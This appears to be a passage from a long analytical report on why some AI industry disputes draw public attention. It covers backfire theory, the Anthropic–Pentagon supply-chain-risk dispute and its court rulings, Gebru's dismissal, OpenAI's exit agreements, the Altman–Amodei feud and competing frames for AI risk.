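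The usual reply to Bennett is that without a protagonist there would be no attention at all. Small and colleagues make the same argument about charity. In 1987 Americans sent $700,000 to help Jessica McClure, a toddler who had fallen down a well in Texas. The money could have saved more lives elsewhere, but without her most of the donors might have given nothing. The researchers call this a "second best" outcome. The failed replications have weakened the argument as it applies to charity. It seems stronger for news, judging by the Gemini complaint. Nobody could name a person responsible, and even a well-supported campaign got only a few days of coverage.

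Job losses and deception, which belong to the largest group in the counts by Allaham and colleagues, can get extensive news coverage without a central figure. A central figure matters most when the public cannot see the subject, such as how a company tests its models or how its board works.

Campaigners know this and choose their cases to suit. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules for technology companies, presents the Raine lawsuit in its *Litigation Case Study* as a way to change the whole industry. Garcia tied the attention she attracted to a specific rule when she went to Sacramento to support the bill that became California's law. OpenAI's directors also had a rule to defend, that a nonprofit board may overrule a company for the sake of its mission. But in the five days when reporters wanted to hear from them, they published almost nothing beyond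 a short first statement about Altman's candour. Toner's detailed account came six months later.

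## Punishment: when retaliation draws the attention

A punishment can bring a dispute to people who would otherwise never have heard of it. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, and reporters then went looking for the disagreement behind it. The same can happen when a company or government punishes a critic. A punishment event is a visible sanction against a party to a dispute, such as a dismissal, blacklisting or lawsuit. It happens on a particular day to a particular person or organisation, so reporters have a date and a central character, which the Gemini complaint lacked.

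In 2005 the writer Mike Masnick named one version of this the Streisand effect. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand had sued a photographer for $50 million because his online archive of the Californian coast included a picture of her house. The picture had been downloaded six times before she sued, twice by her lawyers. More than 400,000 people visited the site in the month after the lawsuit became news. The story is weak evidence that retaliation draws attention, because people don't retell cases in which a lawsuit kept a picture obscure.

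### The backfire model

In *Repression, backfire, and the theory of transformative events*, Hess and Martin (2006) used "backfire" to mean public outrage at an event. They argued that it occurs only when an audience sees the event as unjust and news of it reaches enough receptive people that the authorities have to take notice. The 1991 beating of Rodney King by Los Angeles police officers caused outrage after television stations showed a bystander's video of it. Officers had beaten other people far more seriously, but those beatings caused little outrage because few outsiders knew about them.

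Hess and Martin thought that repression usually does not backfire, because those responsible have five ways of preventing it:

- **Cover-up.** Indonesian forces committed massacres in East Timor before the one at Dili in 1991, some of them worse. No Westerners or video cameras were present, and hardly anybody abroad reacted.
- **Devaluing the target.** People care less about an attack on somebody they think is a liar, a crank or a danger.
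- **Reinterpretation.** The authorities present the attack as something else, such as self-defence or ordinary law enforcement.
- **Official channels.** An inquiry, a court case or an expert panel holds out the promise of justice and makes the original act look legitimate.
- **Intimidation and bribery.** Witnesses and supporters have reasons to keep quiet if they might lose their jobs or gain something.

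Two of Hess and Martin's three main cases involve beatings or killings. The third is more relevant to a company and its critics. In 1972 the authorities in California arrested John Richardson, a doctor who treated cancer patients with laetrile, a substance from apricot kernels. Earlier arrests of laetrile doctors had caused no wide reaction, but Richardson belonged to the John Birch Society, a right-wing organisation whose members were ready to campaign for him. By 1977 his defence committee had 30,000 members, and by 1978 seventeen states had legalised or decriminalised laetrile. A later clinical trial found no benefit from the drug, so punishment can win somebody a following whether or not they are right. Hess and Martin concluded from this case that institutional sanctions, as opposed to violence, will not backfire unless the target has an organised movement to call on.

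The backfire model is based on cases in which backfire had happened, and its conclusions were presented as hypotheses, so it has been tested less than its tidiness suggests. Its list of tactics is also broad. Martin, in *Theory and backfire*, found the same five in cases ranging from massacres to dismissals, but almost anything an employer says in its own defence, true or not, will fit one of them. If a company says it dismissed someone for leaking secrets, that counts as devaluing the target, even if the person did leak them. The model can help explain why people hear about one sanction and not another, but it can't show which sanctions were unfair.

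### Two attempts to measure it

In 2018 the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied what happened when the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. They collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China, along with app download rankings, Twitter posts and Wikipedia page views. They used Hong Kong, where Instagram was not blocked, as a comparison.

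After China blocked Instagram, the number of people in the sample posting each day fell by almost half, from 6,368 to 3,376. The other 53 per cent kept posting through a virtual private network (VPN), software that gets around the block. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. Once people had a VPN, they could also reach sites that the government had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts from the mainland rose by more than 600 per cent that day, and blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including some on the Tiananmen Square crackdown, received about 160,000 extra views.

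Hobbs and Roberts called this a gateway effect rather than a Streisand effect, since Instagram itself lost users. People wanted to keep a habit and came across political content by accident while doing so. The effect depends on something people already use every day, so it probably has little bearing on a dismissed researcher whom most people had never heard of. It might matter if a government banned a popular chatbot.

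Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, examine more directly what happens when a government punishes a critic. They studied 36 well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned between 2010 and 2017 and who still had active Twitter accounts. They compared tweets from before and after the arrests by the prisoners, by followers who had shared, mentioned or replied to the prisoners' posts, and by 14 similar figures who had stayed free. They also tracked Google searches for the prisoners' names.

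After release, the prisoners tweeted less, and the average tone of what they wrote about the regime rose from minus 0.7 in the month before arrest to plus 0.15 in the month after release, on a scale from minus 1 to plus 1. The arrests did not deter others. The prisoners' followers became somewhat more critical of the regime, though not all of those changes were statistically significant, and similar figures who had stayed free carried on as before. Searches for the prisoners' names rose sharply after the arrests and soon returned to their earlier level.

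Pan and Siegel expected repression to draw attention only where it is public, the target is prominent and bystanders do not feel more at risk themselves. Each follower risked very little by joining in on Twitter. An employee who signs a letter against their own company is much easier to identify and has more to lose.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest test in AI is the dispute between the American government and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order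 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and noted that nearly all of it was undisputed.

Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its ordinary ones, permitting offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example. But they had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets with no human involved. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

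In autumn 2025 Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up all but two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael courteously exchanged draft wording by email for three months. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" term.

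The disagreement became public in stages. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on both uses, and newspapers began to print accounts of the talks from unnamed sources. On 12 February he discussed the subject in an interview with *The New York Times*. On 24 February he met Hegseth. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable. He also gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products might be sabotaged. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to obtain Claude without the limits.

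Amodei publicly refused two days later, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He also disclosed both threats and said they contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Michael did not write the four-page memo justifying the decision until 2 March, and the formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. Michael had emailed Amodei that morning about their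 latest draft contract, saying that they were "very close".

In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic said that no amount of intimidation would change its position. CTV News reported that no American company had publicly been labeled a supply chain risk before. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. On 9 March Anthropic filed challenges in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. It sued in California over one, and challenges under the other go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

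### The arguments on each side

Hegseth mainly argued that elected leaders and their commanders choose how to fight within the law, and that a supplier that attaches its own conditions gains a veto no voter gave it. Michael added a security argument, writing that Claude is a black box its maker could alter and that Anthropic had become hostile during the talks. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon call them for permission whenever it needed an exception.

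By the appeal hearing in May, the government had reduced this to a question of trust. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, was more moderate. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that the military faces real uncertainty when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of something the military depends on.

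Anthropic's answer on weapons was mostly practical. Amodei said current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule them out forever, and that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve reliability. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now assemble them into a profile of anybody, so requiring use to be "lawful" protects people less than it seems to. Anthropic also denied having any back door or off switch, and its lawyers said that if the Pentagon did not trust Claude, it could stop buying it. In the first days, Lawfare, a site about national security law, granted that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability but thought the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

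### What the courts decided

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second law. An order by the D.C. Circuit (2026) that day listed briefs from outsiders including the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers, an unusual range for a dispute over a software contract.

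On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it the hearing that the Constitution requires. The two limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and raised its clearance. Officials mentioned a supply chain risk only after the talks had reached the press. She also pointed out that the government was discussing cooperation on Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, which made little sense if the government feared sabotage. She wrote that announcing the punishment on social media before the formal process began made sense only as an attempt to make an example of a critic. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

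The administration was divided. A week later, a senior Pentagon official insisted that the blacklist stood despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the ruling in detail. The majority held that the second law, passed in 2018, covers any person who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use the same version for ever. The judges agreed that the company's advocacy was protected speech, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company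 for refusing a contract term.

Judge Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive sabotage rather than a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the first, narrower law. So Lin's ruling removed one label, but the other stayed in force.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Five weeks later, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree.

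Both courts ruled on the sanction without having to decide whether a machine should select human targets or what the government may do with purchased data.

### Did the punishment or the disagreement draw the attention?

The two limits had existed for about two years without becoming a public issue. The press was already covering the dispute over them before Hegseth made his threat, and Lin described the coverage by late February as extensive. So the dispute could make news without a punishment, at least once Amodei had begun to argue it publicly.

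Downloads of the Claude app are a rough daily measure of wider interest. According to Sensor Tower figures reported by TechCrunch, the app was just outside the top 100 free apps in Apple's American store at the end of January. It spent much of February in the top 20, after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl. It was sixth on Wednesday 25 February, fourth on Thursday, when Amodei refused, and first on Saturday, the day after Trump and Hegseth acted.

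That suggests the dispute had public attention before the punishment and got more after it. The comparison is imperfect, because a chart position does not show how many people downloaded the app, and some of them may have wanted a chatbot and had no view about the Pentagon. Refusal and punishment also came only a day apart. Amodei had announced the threats in the same statement as his refusal, so by Thursday readers were already following a story about a company facing retaliation.

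The other suppliers provide better evidence. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Whether the military should use AI for surveillance is a question for every supplier, but vendors who agreed without argument did not become national news by doing so. Anthropic's decision that February to loosen its safety policy, which involved no sanction, also seems to have drawn much less interest.

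The punishment also kept the story in the news for most of the year, because each lawsuit and ruling gave reporters a new event. By September the headlines were about the sanction. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and ABC News' *Federal appeals court declines to block Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic* (2026) both mention the blacklisting in their titles but not weapons or surveillance. The disagreement probably got the dispute into the newspapers, and the punishment made it general news. Trump also contributed, since a president's insults make news whatever their subject.

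This case only partly fits the backfire model. The officials used most of the tactics on Hess and Martin's list. They disparaged Anthropic and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences". They described the measure as managing a procurement risk, and in March they sent the company a late notice with supporting documents, which the appeals judges later treated as curing any earlier failure to consult it. But they publicized the measure instead of covering it up. If Lin is right that they wanted to make an example of the company, they wanted that publicity.

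Anthropic was harmed despite the attention. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it, and Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. She was already known for research showing that commercial facial analysis systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. She and several co-authors had written a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, including their energy use, biased training data and fluent text with no understanding behind it. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She replied with conditions, including that they tell her who had reviewed it,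 and said that if they refused she would work out a date to leave. Google answered that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

On 2 December Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said that she had resigned and that the paper had ignored relevant research. In Hess and Martin's terms this was reinterpretation, though Google could point to her own message in support. Many colleagues were not persuaded, and about 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and others signed a petition supporting her. Within a week Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for how her departure had been received. Nine members of Congress wrote to the company about it the same month.

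*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known papers on language models. Its title refers to systems that recombine language without understanding it, and the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. The episode is the closest AI has come to a pure Streisand effect, because the managers' objections drew attention to the paper.

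The punishment was only one cause of the attention. Gebru had a large following, and the groups ready to support her included Black in AI, which she had co-founded. The killing of George Floyd that May had also led to a national argument over how American companies treated Black employees. Many newspaper readers learned about language models only in passing, in stories about a Black woman's dispute with her employer. The following February, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, saying that she had broken its rules on moving files. Her dismissal drew less coverage, though she was as senior as Gebru.

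### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements included a punishment that the company never carried out. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned.

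The document combined two of the five tactics by using a threat to people's money to enforce secrecy. It seems to have worked for years, but it failed because a few people would not sign. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who said he had been prepared to give up equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. The timing also helped Piper's story. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, had resigned that week, and Leike had written that safety was taking a back seat to new products.

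Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that allowed for it and bore his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism or take anyone's equity.

General newspapers covered the affair, but the OpenAI story most people heard that week was the actress Scarlett Johansson's complaint, on 20 May, that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers. Yet the exit agreements produced the quickest correction of any case here. OpenAI had little to lose by giving way, and its staff were angry, including people it needed to keep. When a company depends on a few specialists, they can embarrass it on their own, before the wider public has noticed.

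### Sanctions that drew less notice

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher in Sutskever's group, in April 2024. The technology site The Information reported that the company suspected him of leaking. Two months later, on a podcast popular with people who work in AI, he said he had sent the board a memo describing OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign spies as badly inadequate, and that managers had warned him for doing so. He said the "leak" was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

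Judged by the public interest, his complaint was at least as serious as Gebru's, since it concerned whether a hostile state could steal the most advanced AI, but it had little effect on the public. For two months, the only published explanation of his dismissal was his employer's. Outsiders could not judge the leak, and many people would expect an employer to punish someone for sharing an internal document. The same week, he also published a long essay predicting that AI would match human experts by 2027, and the essay attracted much more interest than his dismissal.

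The 2025 subpoenas were even less visible. While defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small group campaigning for AI regulation, said that a sheriff's deputy had delivered his subpoena at home in August as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. It covered, among other things, private messages about SB 53, a Californian AI safety bill that Encode was supporting. Calvin made the subpoena public on 10 October, after the bill had become law. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that the company had good reason to ask who was funding groups that had sided with Musk. Encode said that Musk was not funding it. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote on X that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

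| Sanction | When the target's account appeared | The punisher's explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, December 2020 | the same day | she resigned | worldwide coverage, an apology, a letter from Congress |
| Exit agreements, until May 2024 | when a few people refused to sign | Altman had not known | OpenAI dropped the terms within a week |
| Aschenbrenner, April 2024 | about two months later | he leaked | little change |
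| Subpoenas, from August 2025 | about two months later | ordinary evidence-gathering | some coverage, mostly specialist |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | the same day | a risk to security | months of general news, conflicting court rulings |

Speed seems to matter. Gebru and Anthropic responded the same day, while journalists were still deciding what the story was, whereas Aschenbrenner and Calvin responded after the events were no longer new.

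The other difference is how easily an outsider could accept the punisher's explanation. Leaking and collecting evidence for a lawsuit are familiar explanations, but calling an American company with a top-secret clearance a threat to national security takes more explaining. Hess and Martin's point about organised support fits Gebru well. It also fits Anthropic in its own way, since a company with lawyers and millions of users does not need a movement. It fits the subpoenas badly. Several of the nonprofits were campaign groups and knew one another, but a subpoena is already an official channel, and most people don't find one shocking.

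Five cases cannot establish any of this firmly, and they differ from one another in many ways. Árpád Pusztai, a British food scientist whose employer suspended him in 1998, would fit the pattern of the prominent cases, but he, like the others, is an example people remember.

### The people who stay silent

Memorable cases are a biased sample. People who are frightened into silence give journalists nothing to report, so the sanctions we know about are disproportionately those that failed to keep people quiet. Before OpenAI's exit agreements became public in May 2024, for example, an observer might have seen how few former employees criticized the company publicly and concluded that few had complaints.

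Pan and Siegel's results are somewhat reassuring, since other Saudi critics kept speaking after the arrests. But they contrast their findings with a 2017 study by Christopher Sullivan and Christian Davenport of a protest organisation, some of whose members suffered repression at a demonstration. Members who had stayed away later withdrew from the organisation. AI company employees are probably more like those members than like anonymous followers on Twitter. They belong to an organisation, their managers know who they are, and much of their wealth may depend on the company's goodwill. In June 2024, shortly after OpenAI dropped its threat, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks, and six of them withheld their names.

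In the Anthropic case, the evidence of a chilling effect is mainly predictions by people with a stake in the outcome. Lin cited 38 employees of major AI companies who told her the sanctions would discourage professional debate about the dangers of AI. She also cited trade associations whose members feared that the government could treat them the same way without warning. The government did not contest that the measures were severe enough to discourage an ordinary person from speaking.

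Anthropic had the resources to resist, and its lawyers kept its argument in the news for months. After seeing this, a smaller firm might decide to sign. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. A replacement that accepts them will have no reason to make its objections public.

Nonprofits can also lose their freedom to speak for less obvious reasons, such as being unable to get insurance. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that also received one of OpenAI's subpoenas. He said insurers refused to cover the group afterwards.

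## Rival sides and rival frames

A dispute can involve a fight between two named parties, as with the Pentagon and Anthropic, or a conflict between two interpretations of the same facts. When a company warns that its own technology is dangerous, some people conclude that the danger must be real, and others that the company wants rules its smaller competitors cannot afford. Either kind of contest can occur without the other. In the Gemini complaint, Google and its critics disagreed about whether an "experimental" release was a deployment, but no other AI company took the critics' side, so there was little fighting between rival parties for the public to follow.

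### Why a fight draws a crowd

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960). A few people fight while a crowd watches, and the crowd often decides who wins because any onlooker may join in. "Nothing attracts a crowd as quickly as a fight," he wrote (quoted in Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of students' notes on the book). Onlookers rarely join both sides in equal numbers, so the losing side has a reason to call for help and the winning side has a reason to keep everyone else out.

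Schattschneider had worked out most of this in an address three years earlier, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957). He argued that if Harry steps into a quarrel between Tom and Dick, the quarrel changes no matter what Harry does. He called widening a conflict its "socialization" and narrowing it its "privatization". People who want to narrow a conflict appeal to privacy, local control or free enterprise, while those who want to widen it appeal to justice, equality or free speech. The surest way to win is to keep a disagreement out of public hands altogether, because then no official has the power to settle it.

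Schattschneider offered this as an unprovable way of looking at politics. It fits some AI disputes better than others, and it fits the Gemini complaint well. Google gave short answers and waited, while PauseAI UK tried to recruit legislators. OpenAI and xAI had also been late with safety reports, so they had little to gain by joining in.

The idea that the weaker side takes a dispute public while the stronger side tries to keep it quiet only half fits the Pentagon dispute. Amodei, the weaker party, bargained by email for months and made his case in public when the talks were going badly. But Trump and Hegseth, the stronger party, announced their sanctions on social media, presumably because they expected the public, or at least their own supporters, to take their side.

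### Amodei against Altman

OpenAI then took on the role of rival. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was already on bad terms with Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, who had been a senior researcher at OpenAI before leaving to found Anthropic with several colleagues. In early 2026 Altman called an Anthropic Super Bowl campaign "clearly dishonest", and at a summit in India the two men refused to hold hands for a group photograph with the prime minister, Narendra Modi (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*).

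They seemed to agree on the Pentagon's demands, though. In the week of Hegseth's deadline, Altman publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, and many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting them too. On 27 February, a few hours after Trump banned Anthropic from federal work, Altman announced that the Pentagon would use OpenAI's models on its classified networks.

OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, OpenAI executives said the contract secured the same limits by other means. The contract cited existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it allowed OpenAI to build software that would refuse forbidden requests. Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that a usage policy guarantees nothing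 on its own. She said Anthropic had relied on one because it had already removed some of the usual safeguards from the models it gave the military.

Critics found gaps in the contract. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own weapons policy at any time, although he thought the contract did tie it to current interpretations of surveillance law. Mulligan conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying commercial data about Americans, which was one of Anthropic's main worries. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, called the extra terms "window dressing".

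This was a serious argument about whether contract terms or technical controls are better at restraining an army, but the two chief executives' remarks about each other were easier to follow. That Friday, Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, and the technology site The Information published it the following Wednesday, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*. In it, he called Altman's statements "straight up lies", accused him of "dictator-style praise to Trump", and described OpenAI's staff as "gullible" and its supporters as "Twitter morons".

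Altman defended himself in a question-and-answer session on X that Saturday, where he admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". He said he had wanted to calm the conflict before it damaged the whole industry, and he called the sanction on Anthropic a very bad decision. He was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected executives more than officials who answer to voters, and he said he was terrified of AI companies that "act like they have more power than the government".

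By Monday, Altman was conceding more. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI would add an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of Americans. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) reports that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would also be unable to use OpenAI's services.

On 5 March Amodei apologised for the tone of his memo, which he said did not reflect his considered views. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the memo had annoyed people who were otherwise on his side, partly because so many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic. The same day, Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

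Altman said he had stepped in to end the fight, but his deal widened it. People who sided with Anthropic, who until then could do little except say so, could now delete ChatGPT and install Claude.

### How many people switched

Some users switched from ChatGPT to Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that users spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X and wrote guides to moving to Claude. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the app-data firm Sensor Tower that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. Claude's American downloads rose 37 per cent on the Friday and a further 51 per cent on the Saturday. On 2 March, Claude had more downloads in the United States than ChatGPT for the first time.

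Lee gives no totals for the removals, so the most quoted figure, a rise of 295 per cent, could reflect a large or small loss of users. Other numbers in the same analysis suggest a small loss. ChatGPT had 13 per cent fewer American users on the Saturday than on the Friday, but only 2 per cent fewer than a week earlier, so much of the drop may have been the usual weekend dip. Its mobile audience was still about 60 times the size of Claude's.

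The estimates also conflict. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's American downloads fell by 5 per cent on the Sunday, while Similarweb figures in Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off* showed a rise of almost 4 per cent.

Surveys are a better guide to whether the switch lasted. The research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Claude's share was 3.0 per cent in early March, 4.4 per cent in mid-March and 4.3 per cent in early April. Claude was the only service with a statistically significant rise, but the rise is not significant under a stricter test that corrects for the number of services compared. Each round included only 50 to 90 Claude users, and the first took place after the Pentagon deal, so the share before the deal is unknown. Epoch AI warns that the survey cannot show why people switched.

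By the end of May, ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market had fallen below half for the first time, to 46.4 per cent, according to Sensor Tower figures in Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026). Gemini had 27.7 per cent and Claude about 10.3 per cent. The decline had started long before the boycott, so the boycott alone doesn't explain it. Digiday cites a third firm, Apptopia, which found that ChatGPT's share of American chatbot app use fell from 57 to 42 per cent between August 2025 and February 2026. Gemini's share nearly doubled over the same months, from 13 to 25 per cent, although Google took no part in the feud.

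The feud probably sped up a change that was already under way and introduced Claude to people who had never considered it. That is a remarkable effect for a dispute about contract terms, even if the great majority of ChatGPT's users carried on as before.

### What a frame is, and what happens when frames compete

In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman gave the definition of framing that most researchers now use. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment, a remedy, or some combination of these.

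Early experiments usually gave people a single frame. In a 1997 study, Thomas Nelson and his colleagues showed students a television report about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Students who saw the rally presented as a matter of free speech were more willing to tolerate it than those who saw it presented as a threat to public order. In politics, though, people often hear competing frames.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman therefore tested competition between arguments in 2007. The issues were a proposal to limit a city's growth and an extremist group's request to hold a rally. They first asked a separate group to rate arguments so that they could sort the strong from the weak. That group found protecting open space a strong argument for limiting growth, for example, and the economic cost a strong argument against it. Other participants then read one argument, several on the same side, or arguments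 on opposite sides.

A strong argument alone changed opinions. Two strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled out, so readers ended up close to people who had read nothing. Repeating a weak argument added little to its effect, and opposing a strong argument with a weak one could make the strong one more effective. "Strong" here means that people found an argument persuasive, whether or not it was true.

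This suggests that competing interpretations can bring an issue to people's attention without changing their average opinion much. But when Chong and Druckman repeated the exercise in 2010 with days or weeks between the messages, most people gave more weight to whichever one they had heard last. Few people follow AI safety continuously, so a campaigner may gain more by speaking late than by speaking often.

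### Four frames for AI

Entman's elements make it easier to see what the main frames in AI disputes disagree about.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to humanity | AI more capable than people could escape control and kill everyone | companies are racing to build what they cannot control | slow down or stop, by international agreement |
| Race with China | an authoritarian rival could get the most powerful technology first | rules that hold American firms back, and sales of advanced chips | build faster, restrict exports |
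| Present harms | AI already discriminates, deceives and exploits workers | companies that deploy it carelessly | enforce and extend existing law |
| Capture or marketing | companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit | the leading AI companies | distrust their warnings |

The best-known expression of the first frame came in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who hold this view say it makes no sense to wait for proof when the proof would be an irreversible catastrophe.

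*How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (Boine, 2026) traces the second frame to matches of the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, and in 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie. Two months later, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and an American magazine soon wrote of an AI cold war.

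Boine argues that this comparison made export controls seem natural and cooperation on safety seem naive, and that it helped create the rivalry it described. She points out that the Chinese plan never mentioned the United States. Her evidence for where the language came from is stronger than her evidence that it caused the policies, since American officials had other reasons to worry about a powerful competitor. People who use the frame would also say that the competition is real whatever it is called.

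Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued for the third frame in March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They argued that the letter focused on imaginary future risks and ignored people companies were already harming, such as badly paid data workers and artists whose work the systems had copied. In their view, the danger comes from what companies choose to do, and talk of all-powerful machines distracts from it.

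### Sacks against Clark

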